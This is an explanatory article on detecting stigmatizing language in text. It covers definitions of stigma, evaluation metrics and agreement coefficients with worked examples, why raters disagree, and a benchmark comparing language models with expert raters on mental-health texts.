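# Stigma detection in text as a subjective task, and how to evaluate classifiers for it

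## What stigma detection is and how classifiers are usually scored

Stigma detection is the task of deciding whether a text stigmatizes a group of people, such as those who use drugs, have a mental illness or stutter. Most of the work goes into building classifiers, which are programs that label a text, for example as "stigmatizing" or "not stigmatizing". Researchers train and test classifiers on texts labeled by human raters (many papers call them "annotators"), who often disagree about stigma.

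*A theory-informed deep learning approach to extracting and characterizing substance use-related stigma* (Roesler, Johnny and colleagues, 2024) gives "my sister is a hopeless alcoholic" as an example of stigmatizing language from Reddit. A careful rater could easily agree, because the speaker defines the sister by her condition and, with "hopeless", repeats the common belief that heavy drinkers never recover. Another careful rater could disagree, because the speaker is describing one person, perhaps after years of failed treatment, and makes no claim about anyone else who drinks. The wording alone isn't enough to decide which rater is right, and whether there is a right answer is itself disputed.

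### Two definitions of stigma

Most later research starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*, which defines stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Goffman immediately added that stigma depends on the relationship between an attribute and what people expect of the person who has it. For example, people without a college degree hid that fact in some American jobs, while the few graduates in other jobs hid their degrees. Goffman's catalog of stigmas includes physical deformity, race, religion, and the "blemishes" that people infer from a record of mental disorder, addiction or alcoholism. Goffman also makes a point relevant to text, that stigmatized people mostly hold the same beliefs about identity as everyone else, so they may agree, at least for moments, that they fall short.

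Nearly forty years later, Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, found that researchers used the word in many ways, often without defining it, and proposed a fuller account. In their account, people pick out a human difference and label it, then stereotype those who have it by tying the label to bad traits through widely held beliefs. The label also separates "them" from "us", as when people say that someone *is* a schizophrenic but *has* cancer. Labeled people lose status and face discrimination, and they end up with worse jobs, housing or health. For Link and Phelan, stigma exists when labeling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occur together, and only where the people doing the labeling have enough social, economic or political power for it to have serious consequences.

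Link and Phelan argue for the power condition with the example of patients in a psychiatric program, who may label some of the clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. Every component of stigma is present, but the clinicians do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients cannot do them serious harm. Link and Phelan add that without the power condition, the concept would also cover lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors.

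This definition describes a social process, and a single post can show only part of it. Labels, stereotypes and the split between "us" and "them" appear in words. Status loss and discrimination happen to people, in places like hiring offices and clinics, though a text can call for them or report them. Power depends on who the speaker and the target are, and a post may contain no information about that.

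Research teams therefore rewrite the definition as something a rater can apply. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, start from Link and Phelan's definition, but their raters mark stigma as present when a text directs any one of the following at people with a mental health condition or those close to them: a negative trait, a negative emotional reaction, discriminatory treatment, demeaning language, or a diagnosis used as a metaphor. This working definition is much wider than Link and Phelan's, because it doesn't require their components to occur together or raters to establish who holds power. The sentence about the sister is still in doubt, because "hopeless" looks like a negative trait, but the codebook excludes negative descriptions that are specific to a situation and imply no general attitude toward the group.

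### Several tasks under one name

Some systems look for text in which the writer stigmatizes other people. Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024), in *Words Matter*, call this directed stigma, as in a post that begins "I have no empathy for drug addicts". They searched for it in general and medical forums on Reddit. They avoided forums where drug users talk to each other because they reasoned that stigmatizing words there are often about the writer, or about something that happened to the writer. They also distinguish directed stigma from structural stigma, which is found in laws and institutions.

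Other systems look for reports of stigma that someone has suffered. Roesler and colleagues give the example "My husband took away the kids and said I'd never get clean." Here the writer is the target of the stigma, so a moderator who removed the post as harmful would silence the person harmed. Roesler and colleagues trained one classifier to detect stigma the writer has already experienced and another to detect stigma the writer expects, such as being fired if an employer learns about their drinking.

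In self-stigma, writers apply the stereotype to themselves, as in "I'm such a pathetic drunk", though it is often much less explicit. Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, look for it in mental health conversations using a psychological model with four stages, in which a person is aware of a stereotype, agrees with it, applies it to themselves and suffers harm as a result. The outward signs they search for are avoidance, denial, self-blame, defensiveness and worry about what others think. They give their detector each turn together with the preceding dialogue, because a patient who changes the subject may just have finished with it, and only the question that came just before can show that the patient is avoiding the question.

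The term "enacted" means different things in different datasets. Roesler and colleagues use "enacted stigma" for something that happened to the writer. Baes and colleagues use "expressed/enacted" for stigma from the person doing the stigmatizing, and "perceived/experienced" for what happens to the target. Their yes-or-no label covers both kinds. Of the 87 texts they finally marked as containing stigma, 49 were expressed or enacted, 15 were perceived or experienced, and 23 were both.

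The border between these tasks is hardest to draw when a text quotes stigma. Baes and colleagues separate texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it, and they count a plain description of an incident as display. Their examples of texts that contain stigma include "Someone in my class at uni said people with schizophrenia are all violent". Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) instead label by the writer's stance in *StutterStigma-TR*, a dataset of Turkish posts about stuttering. A post is stigmatizing if it endorses the quoted words or repeats them without clear distance, supportive if it criticizes them, and "non-stigmatizing/contextual", the middle label, if it only reports them. Both rules are reasonable, but the second would most likely give the middle label to the sentence that Baes and colleagues count as stigma.

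### Why toxicity and sentiment tools do not do the job

Programs that detect toxicity, hate speech or negative sentiment existed well before stigma classifiers, but they don't detect quite the same thing. Roesler and colleagues note that hate speech commonly means an act of disparaging a person or group. Stigma includes such acts, and also subtler kinds of distancing, from others and from oneself. A pitying remark that treats a grown man with schizophrenia as a child is stigmatizing but contains no insult. A person describing stigma they have suffered may quote many offensive words that other people used. Self-stigma is usually negative in tone but attacks only the writer. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh point out that toxicity tools also tend to flag neutral or supportive posts simply because they mention a disability.

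Baes and colleagues compared their stigma labels for 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts with the output of older classifiers. They found no reliable association with general sentiment (p = .277), sentiment toward the target (p = .306) or hate speech (p = .813), and the correlation with toxicity scores was 0.064. The team deliberately picked many borderline texts, including ones on which language models disagreed. This could have weakened the association, so the overlap may be larger in ordinary posts. The result does show that the older tools are little use for detecting stigma in difficult cases.

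The large language models that Baes and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they labeled a question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia as stigma, apparently because the subject is grim. They also often missed a post that raters had marked as structural stigma, in which two autistic adults feared that pandemic relief money would not reach disabled people.

### What people use it for

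The main use of stigma detection so far is research on public attitudes at a scale that surveys cannot match. Baes and colleagues, for example, want to track stigma over time and see whether health campaigns reduce it. Another use is content moderation. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (2024) discusses a stigma detector for this purpose, while Dölek and Sadeghzadeh intend theirs to support human reviewers, not to remove posts by itself. In medicine, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) describes a system that searches patient notes for 251 stigmatizing terms and then classifies the matches by context. The system covers both AI-written drafts and the versions that clinicians finalize.

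### From posts to a test score

That clinical system uses a word list and rules. Building most other systems starts with choosing texts. Stigma is rare in a random sample, so teams look for texts that are more likely to contain it. About 85% of the texts in the first round by Baes and colleagues contained none, and in a later round they used a language model to pick likely candidates. Roesler and colleagues kept posts that matched keywords such as "shame", "worthless" and "husband". Dölek and Sadeghzadeh collected 6,262 posts containing Turkish words for stuttering, and 6,019 remained after they removed duplicates and unusable items. Of these, 41% were labeled "stigmatizing", but that share is a poor estimate of how common stigma is on the platform.

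The next step is to label the text. Roesler and colleagues had three raters mark passages independently and then reconcile their differences. In the Turkish project, four raters with training in speech and language therapy divided up the posts, so most posts had one rater. They discussed difficult posts as a group, and all four labeled a separate subset to measure agreement. Bouzoubaa and colleagues labeled a sample of 200 posts by hand, repeating the exercise until they agreed well enough, and then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to label the rest of their 16,277 drug-related posts.

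However a text is labeled, it ends up with one reference label, which researchers use to score classifiers. Many papers call this the "gold label" or "ground truth". If a team combines several raters' labels by majority vote or discussion, the result is an aggregated label. This label doesn't show whether the raters split three to one or all four agreed.

The team then divides the texts into a training set and a test set. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh used 4,815 posts for training, a tenth of them to choose between settings, and held back 1,204 for the test. During training, a program adjusts the classifier until its output matches the reference labels as closely as possible. The test posts must be new to the classifier, so the team removed duplicates before the split. For the same reason, Lan and colleagues kept all the turns of a conversation in the same set. A large language model can skip training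 and answer from written instructions, but it is tested the same way, by comparing its answers with the reference labels and counting how many match.

### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

The counts go into a confusion table. The one below is calculated from the rates Baes and colleagues published for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, when they asked it about stigma without a definition or examples.

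| | Reference label: stigma | Reference label: no stigma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: stigma** | 75 true positives (TP) | 192 false positives (FP) | 267 |
| **Model: no stigma** | 12 false negatives (FN) | 191 true negatives (TN) | 203 |
| **Total** | 87 | 383 | 470 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the reference label. Here it is (75 + 191) / 470 = 0.57. A model that always answered "no stigma" would have scored 0.81.

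Precision is the share of flagged texts that carry the stigma label, TP / (TP + FP) = 75 / 267 = 0.28. Recall is the share of stigma texts that the model flags, TP / (TP + FN) = 75 / 87 = 0.86. The model caught most of the stigma texts, but nearly three in four of its flags were false alarms. Precision also depends on how common stigma is in the test set. Roesler and colleagues cite a study of Chinese posts about depression in which 6% were stigmatizing. With the same error rates on posts with that share of stigma, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

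F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. In counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 150 / 354 = 0.42. This leaves out true negatives, so many papers also compute F1 for the negative class, 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 382 / 586 = 0.65, and average the two to get macro-F1, here 0.54. Lan and colleagues use both F1 scores to check that a simulated patient expresses self-stigma where the conversation calls for it and not elsewhere. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also report macro-F1: 73.5% on average for their three labels, and 85.2% on the same data after merging the two labels that are not stigma, which makes the task easier.

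AUC (area under the curve) applies to classifiers that give each text a score, say from 0 to 1, rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stigma text scores higher than a randomly chosen text without stigma, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives a rough AUC if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. There are 87 × 383 = 33,321 pairs of one stigma text and one other text. The model ranks 75 × 191 = 14,325 of them correctly, gets 12 × 192 = 2,304 backwards, and ties on the remaining 16,692. Adding half the ties to the correct pairs gives an AUC of (14,325 + 8,346) / 33,321 = 0.68. A graded score would break most of the ties, which could raise or lower the AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whatever cut-off is used to flag texts.

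All of these scores treat the reference label as correct.

### Agreement coefficients

To find out how far the labels can bear that weight, researchers have two or more raters label the same texts and compare. The simplest measure is the share of texts on which they agree. It flatters raters when one label is rare, because two people who almost always say "no" will agree most of the time without reading anything. An agreement coefficient corrects for this:

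coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, the usual coefficient for agreement between two raters, corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters label 100 posts. Both say "stigmatizing" for 10 and both say "not" for 80. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater alone saying "stigmatizing" for 5. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater said "stigmatizing" 15% of the time, so the agreement expected from random labeling at those rates is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

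The other common coefficients have the same form but estimate chance agreement differently. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters by pooling everyone's labels. Krippendorff's alpha also pools them, adds a small correction for sample size, and can be used when some labels are missing. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on some of the texts, and its estimate of chance agreement falls as one label becomes rare. In the example, which has two labels, that estimate is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, compared with 0.745 for kappa. The next table compares the example with a second imaginary set of 100 posts. The raters again disagree on 10 posts, but they agree on "stigmatizing" for 45 and on "not" for 45.

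| | Stigma in 15% of labels | Stigma in 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The raters disagree on ten posts in every cell, but when stigma is rare, kappa and alpha drop and AC1 rises. A kappa of 0.61 and an AC1 of 0.87 can therefore come from the same labels. Even two kappas are hard to compare if one dataset is balanced and the other is not, or if one team used two labels and the other three. Baes and colleagues report AC1 for raters who judged news and Reddit texts with few cases of stigma, while Dölek and Sadeghzadeh report kappa for a three-way choice on posts where stigma was common. Comparing the two coefficients would not show which team's raters agreed more.

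## The argument that stigma labels depend on context and perspective

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree but gives no hint of the reason. Raters may be careless, or they may be working from a vague definition, and then better preparation would bring them closer together. Some researchers argue that part of the disagreement about stigma would remain even among well-prepared raters, because of what stigma is. The argument has four steps:

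1. Stigma is a relation between an attribute and a social setting.
2. Settings differ by community, period and speaker.
3. A text shows only part of its setting.
4. The same words can therefore warrant different labels.

### Why the setting matters

The argument starts from Goffman's remark that the study of stigma needs "a language of relationships, not attributes". In one of his examples, a professional criminal looks over his shoulder before entering a public library in case someone he knows sees him, because reading is embarrassing in his circle. A middle-class boy, whose circle respects reading, walks in without a thought. Goffman soon stops using this language, partly because some important attributes are discrediting almost everywhere in American society. Nearly everyone may therefore give the same label to a text that attacks one of those attributes.

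Later researchers often lost sight of the relation and, according to *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, tended to go back to treating stigma as an attribute of the person who has it. A team does something similar when it labels a string of words "stigmatizing" as if the label described the words alone.

Goffman's book is an example of how labels change over time. It lists homosexuality among the things from which people infer a blemished character, and it mentions psychotherapy as a repair that a gay person might seek, just as someone with a deformity might seek plastic surgery. Although Goffman was describing the attitudes of 1963, many raters today would probably flag the passage, and few would have done so then. Labels also depend on the speaker. "I'm a junkie" at a recovery meeting means something different from "you're a junkie" from a landlord, and some groups reclaim the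 insults that others use against them.

In *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, a team at IBM Research describes its stigma detector and writes that people may label something as stigma in one context but not in another, and that their labels will not be consistent across communities or over time. The team adds that avoiding the obvious terms can itself be a sign of stigma. For example, a family newsletter might give three paragraphs to one son's new job and a single line to his brother, who is "away for a while". The newsletter contains no offensive word, and only a reader who knows that the brother is in rehab, and how the family usually writes about its children, can recognize the omission as a sign of stigma. The team bases its claims on sociology and its own experience of labeling sentences, and did not test them in an experiment.

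Even if all four steps are right, they show only that the label depends on context. "It is raining" is true in one town and false in another, but that does not make the weather subjective. Similarly, a rater who knew the whole setting of a post might find that only one label fits. To show that the label also depends on who is judging, the argument needs the further premise that people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether a remark stigmatizes someone. Whether this holds for a particular text depends on why its raters disagree.

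### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may lack the context to judge a sentence. One sentence in IBM's training data reads "People with intellectual disabilities are not capable of doing the job." A rater would want to know which job it is, and whether the speaker is an employer turning someone down or a trainer quoting a myth to correct it. The IBM team lists the kinds of questions the sentence raises, including what it assumes, what it leaves unspecified and what might follow from labeling it. Some of these questions have no answer, because a language model generated the sentence and it never had a speaker. Raters have to imagine a setting, and they may imagine different ones. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for toxic comments.

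Raters can also disagree because the definition of stigma is unclear. Suppose someone writes of a colleague, "It's amazing that he can hold down a job with that stutter." A rater who takes stigma to mean hostility will answer "not stigmatizing", while one who includes low expectations will answer "stigmatizing". Both may agree that the remark is friendly and condescending, and differ only in how they use the word "stigma". Link and Phelan found similar differences among researchers, some of whom seemed to use the dictionary's "mark of disgrace", while others meant a related aspect such as stereotyping or rejection.

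Raters also make mistakes. A tired rater may skim "I used to think addicts were just weak. I was wrong", notice only "addicts were just weak", and mark the post as stigma. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who save time by looking for trigger words, but also note that some raters sincerely find certain words toxic wherever they occur. The same label can therefore be one rater's mistake and another's considered opinion.

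The remaining cause is a difference in judgment. Suppose two raters read the sentence "I won't let my brother babysit until he's been sober for a year." Both know the family's history, including a relapse two years ago, and they share a definition under which it is stigmatizing to treat people worse than their own conduct justifies because they have an addiction. One thinks a year is a sensible precaution with small children. The other thinks the brother has been reliable for months and the writer is judging him by a general belief about addicts. They disagree about how much risk justifies treating someone differently, and more facts about the brother may not settle that. In IBM's own example of a stigmatizing sentence, the speaker turned down a babysitter because of the scars on her face. Few raters would defend that decision, because scars don't affect how well someone looks after children.

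The task is subjective in the strong sense only when raters differ in judgment. In the other cases, raters would choose the same label if they had the missing facts, a shared definition or a second look. Zhang and colleagues call such disagreement reducible, because it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise and time, and they call the rest irreducible. When the disagreement is irreducible, a single reference label records one of several views that informed and careful people hold. Philosophers may dispute whether one of those views is correct, but a team building a dataset has no procedure for finding out.

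### Telling the causes apart

Low agreement alone does not show that a task is subjective. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a kappa of 0.25 among pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides, yet few people would call tumor grade a matter of personal values. To learn more, a team has to vary a condition, such as the context shown or the choice of annotators, and check whether the labels change.

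| Cause | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Show raters the thread, the speaker and the setting | Their labels converge |
| Unclear definition | Ask raters which meaning or rule they applied | They name different ones, and agree once they share one |
| Rater error | Show the text again, or ask raters to check their work | They withdraw the label |
| Difference in judgment | Do all of the above, then ask for reasons | Their labels stay apart, and each rater stands by a reason that the others understand |

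The results of each of these tests can be interpreted in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which raters changed their judgments of most comments after seeing more background, but such changes don't always bring raters closer to agreement, since new facts can also give them something new to disagree about. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes measuring self-agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same text again. A rater who changes a label may have made a mistake the first time, but the text may also be a borderline case, or the rater's opinion may have changed.

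*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the causes into those in the data, such as missing context; those in the task, such as an unclear definition; and those in the rater, which include both errors and differences in judgment. To help separate these two, the survey also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn. A tired rater's mistakes are mostly random, while a rater who always counts pity as stigma disagrees systematically. But a rater who has misread the instructions will also make the same mistake every time, so a consistent pattern alone doesn't show a difference in judgment.

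Xu and Jurgens also stress that the causes interact. For example, in a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable people in Chicago, community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student raters did. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the community members' wish to protect their own neighborhoods, which would be a difference in judgment. The members may also have understood local references that the students missed, in which case part of the gap came from missing context. Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership does not determine what any one person will say.

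Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, tried to sort the disagreements in a real dataset by cause. Three raters read Reddit comments about major news events and described the main toxic implication of each by answering a series of questions, such as who the comment is about and whether it concerns their behavior or their nature. The analysis covered 47 English comments that all three had already judged to have a toxic implication. The raters reviewed their answers, corrected mistakes, and assigned each remaining disagreement to a cause.

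Many of the disagreements were between compatible readings. One comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey criticized President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism and also discussed whether God was punishing the country. One rater recorded harm to Muslim Turks as the main implication and another recorded bad behavior by Erdoğan, but the comment contains both. All three raters originally gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to differences in interpretation that they all accepted as valid. When Schouten and colleagues compared the full description of each comment instead of single answers, exact agreement was only 4%, and the same adjustments raised it to 43%.

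The same thing could easily happen with stigma. If raters must choose the main form of stigma in "my sister is a hopeless alcoholic", one may pick the negative trait "hopeless" and another the label "alcoholic", and both would be right. A yes-or-no question would hide this difference. The *ToxiREX* result does not show how many yes-or-no disagreements could be explained this way, because the analysis left out comments whose toxicity was in dispute. The raters also classified their own disagreements, and may have judged each other's answers generously. Xu and Jurgens summarize a 2023 taxonomy that sorts the causes of disagreement into sloppy labeling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common cause in labeling offensive language, a task closer to deciding whether a text is stigmatizing at all.

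### How disagreement came to count as information

Researchers long treated all these causes as noise. Xu and Jurgens trace the standard method to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one true label and estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of answers. In such a model, a rater who holds a minority view looks the same as one who makes mistakes.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that each example has a single correct answer. Most of their evidence came from medical sentences, which seem unlikely to be subjective. In one, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. Raters disagreed about whether the sentence expresses the claim that antibiotics treat typhus, which is implied but not stated. Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the whole distribution of answers, which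 they called "crowd truth", because the spread indicates how clear a sentence is. They also warned that labels go out of date.

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), Basile, Fell and colleagues extended the criticism to testing. They traced disagreement to the rater, the text and the moment of labeling, and argued that comparing a system with one correct answer hides how complex the task is. The same year, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues named this position perspectivism. In its weak version, a team collects several opinions but may still merge them into one label, so the stigma researchers who labeled passages separately and then reconciled their differences would qualify. Strong perspectivism requires the team to keep the separate labels through training and testing. Many later papers cite a 2023 version of this work, with Cabitza as first author, and *Perspectivist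 Approaches to Natural Language Processing* now uses the term for a family of methods that model different human perspectives.

Common practice has changed more slowly. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the usual ways of hiring raters and combining their labels still favor consensus. Part of the reason is how raters are paid. Crowd workers often report that clients reject their work and refuse to pay when their answers deviate from the instructions, so some of the agreement in published datasets may come from workers guessing what the client wants.

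### Would a precise codebook remove the disagreement?

A skeptic could reply that most of this disagreement comes from bad instructions, and that raters with a detailed codebook would agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, provide good evidence for this reply. They distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one view that the team has written down. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people, each with different instructions, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

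| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In an experiment on hate speech, one set of detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement among raters, while a short definition removed none. Raters given only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as raters asked for their personal opinions, which suggests that the definition group relied on their own views. Stigma is often subtler than hate speech, so a codebook for it might leave more cases unresolved.

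The guidelines determined which view the raters applied but could not establish whether that view is right. For example, Baes and colleagues and the Turkish stuttering project have different rules for a post that only reports someone else's stigmatizing remark. Well-trained raters could reach a kappa of 0.78 under either rule, even if the two rules led them to give the same post opposite labels, so kappa would not help anyone choose between the rules.

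Raters who follow a codebook can agree on a label that few readers would choose. Aroyo and Welty give the example of a news sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape "the chaos in the nation's capital". Under the project's guidelines, raters had to treat geographic relations as fixed, so the correct label was that she was in the capital, although the natural reading is that she had left. Aroyo and Welty conclude that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality. That is too sweeping for stigma, where some disagreement comes from a vague definition and a better one would help. But when labels converge under a codebook, the team cannot tell whether it has cleared up a confusion or overruled a difference in judgment. It could find out by asking raters whether each text meets the codebook's definition and, separately, whether they personally find it stigmatizing.

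Codebooks also have gaps. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, so raters must use their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record the guideline they applied to each text along with the label. If two raters cite different rules for the same post, the codebook probably needs work. Disagreement between raters who cite the same rule more likely reflects an error or a difference in judgment.

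Röttger and colleagues argue that the better approach depends on how the labels will be used. A company that moderates posts under one policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find stigmatizing needs descriptive ones. Another advantage of the prescriptive approach is that outsiders can read and dispute the written guidelines. Problems arise when a team does not choose between the approaches, or uses one kind of label to answer a question that needs the other. Most of the stigma datasets described so far are closer to prescriptive, because their raters followed a codebook or talked until they agreed. A high score on such a dataset means that a classifier applies the team's definition well, but people outside the team may not share that definition.

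### Is any label then as good as another?

A stigma label can be wrong even though careful people can disagree about stigma. A rater who marks "I used to think addicts were just weak. I was wrong" as an attack on addicts has misread the post, whatever their view of stigma. A label can also conflict with the rater's own standard, for example if they call "drunks can't be trusted" stigmatizing but not "junkies can't be trusted", with no reason for the difference. Zhang and colleagues observe that people may be slower to call a comment toxic when they agree with it, as when sports fans tolerate insults to a rival team that they would not accept about their own.

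Readers also disagree more about some texts than others. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum between subjective and objective and argue that no real case lies at either end, since raters share at least a language and a culture. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey across eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. The claim that everyone with schizophrenia is violent, stated as the writer's own belief, is probably close to the objective end, and the sentence about the brother who wants to babysit is much further from it.

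Aroyo and Welty go further than the argument requires when they write that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative". Someone can believe there is a fact about whether a remark is stigmatizing and still accept that informed raters disagree and that a majority vote shows only which opinion is more common.

Aroyo and Welty do not accept every label. They set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for a confusing text, and then look for raters who keep disagreeing with the group and rarely agree with anyone else in it. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor work. This method would work less well for stigma than for their medical sentences. If one member of a panel of fifteen stutters and sees condescension where the other fourteen see kindness, the method could wrongly flag that person as careless. Showing raters some of the texts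 again would help distinguish careless raters from those with a different perspective, because a careless rater's answers are more likely to change.

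## How far trained raters agree on what is stigmatizing

Measuring how far experts agree helps show whether careless or inexperienced raters cause most of the disagreement about stigma. The raters for Baes and colleagues' mental health benchmark were two psychology professors who specialize in stigma and two doctoral students who study it. Three raters at a time read news excerpts and Reddit posts that mentioned one of six conditions, such as autism or schizophrenia, and decided whether each text contained stigma. They used a codebook with definitions, rules and examples.

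On average, two raters gave the same answer for 66% of the texts, with an AC1 of 0.40. In the two rounds of labeling for which the team published separate figures, all three raters agreed on 133 of 270 texts, just under half. Because "no stigma" was the more common answer, AC1 makes agreement look higher than Fleiss' kappa does, which is about 0.2 for the same labels.

### A new rater with a lower threshold

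Agreement fell over time. In the second round, three experienced raters were unanimous on 62% of the texts. In the third, the raters were unanimous on only 39%, even though the team had just added a written rule for telling texts that display stigma from texts that discuss it. A doctoral student had also replaced one of the professors. The student found stigma in 67% of the texts, while the two returning raters found it in 30% and 25%.

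These rates imply that the new rater was the one who saw stigma in at least about nine in ten disagreements with each colleague. The new rater seems to have applied a lower threshold rather than been careless, since a careless rater would also have missed much of the stigma that the others noticed. The new rule did not correct this. It did not visibly help the two returning raters either, who agreed with each other on 68% of the texts before it and 69% after, though on different texts. Detailed guidelines had nearly eliminated disagreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so stigma may be harder to define in written guidelines than hate speech. But Baes and colleagues had also selected many borderline texts, on which some rules that work well for ordinary texts would fail.

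When all three raters agreed that a text contained stigma, they mostly agreed on its type. AC1 was 0.82 for whether the stigma was public, structural, associative (directed at relatives or carers) or self-stigma, and 0.89 for whether public stigma took the form of a belief, an emotion or an action. These figures come from only 19 texts, and several types were so rare that raters could agree by leaving the same boxes empty. In the same texts, exact agreement was only 51% on whether the stigma came from the person expressing it, the person experiencing it or both.

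The team settled every disagreement by discussion. The final benchmark has 87 texts with stigma, but all the raters had independently agreed on only 19 of them, so discussion probably decided a large share of the positive labels.

### Language models on the same texts

In May 2026, Baes and colleagues tested four language models on the benchmark: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used five prompts, ranging from a bare question to one that added a definition of stigma, ten examples and the raters' decision rules.

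When prompted with only the question, every model flagged more texts than the raters had. In their final labels, the raters marked 19% of the texts as stigmatizing, while DeepSeek flagged 24% and GPT-5.5 flagged 57%. Gemini still had the best F1 in the experiment with this prompt, 0.51, compared with 0.42 for both Claude and GPT-5.5 and 0.30 for DeepSeek.

Prompting with a definition alone raised F1 for two models and lowered it for the other two. This may be because the prompt quoted Link and Phelan's definition, which is stricter than the raters' rule that any one of five signs was enough for a text to count as stigmatizing.

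The clearest test of the decision rules compares two prompts that both include the definition and examples, only one of which includes the rules. Each cell gives the result without the rules, then with them.

| Model | Texts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% → 17% | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.36 | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.73 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38% → 29% | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
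| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% → 29% | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.71 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% → 43% | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

The rules mostly made the models label fewer texts as stigmatizing, without making them clearly better at telling stigmatizing texts from others. Baes and colleagues conclude that the rules improved performance, particularly by reducing false positives. Accuracy rose for all four models, but even the best result is below the 0.81 that a model would get by always answering "no stigma". Recall fell for every model, and F1 fell for three of the four. Claude's false positives dropped from 86 to 47, while the stigmatizing texts it missed rose from 40 to 56. The prompt listed only four of the raters' five signs of stigma, leaving out the use of a diagnosis as a metaphor.

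Rules helped much more with the question of whose stigma a text conveys. On the 87 stigma texts, Gemini's accuracy rose from 55% to 81%, GPT-5.5's from 69% to 82% and Claude's from 52% to 68%, while DeepSeek's fell from 60% to 58%. The codebook counts any text with self-stigma as both expressed and experienced, because the writer is both the source and the target of the stigma. This convention applies to about a quarter of the stigma texts and may explain part of the gain, since a model could hardly guess it but can easily follow it once it is stated.

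The models were less accurate on finer distinctions. The best model correctly identified the type of stigma (public, structural, associative or self) in 76% of the texts. No model got the full set of stereotypes in a text, such as dangerousness or incompetence, right more than 24% of the time. In an exploratory comparison of the six conditions, Claude overestimated stigma most for schizophrenia, by 23 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for alcoholism. The number of stigma texts varied a lot between conditions, so this difference may not hold in a larger sample.

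The models also tended to make more errors on texts that the raters had found difficult. The team graded each text's difficulty by how much the raters had disagreed and how confident they had been. Averaged over all the models and prompts, the error rate was 24% on easy texts, 36% on moderate ones and 51% on hard ones. The hard texts may require a subtlety that the models lack, or either label may be defensible, in which case some of the "errors" are just the other defensible answer. Baes and colleagues note that discussion had settled all the labels, so "hard" does not mean that the final label is uncertain. But another group of psychologists could have discussed a text just as carefully and chosen the opposite label.

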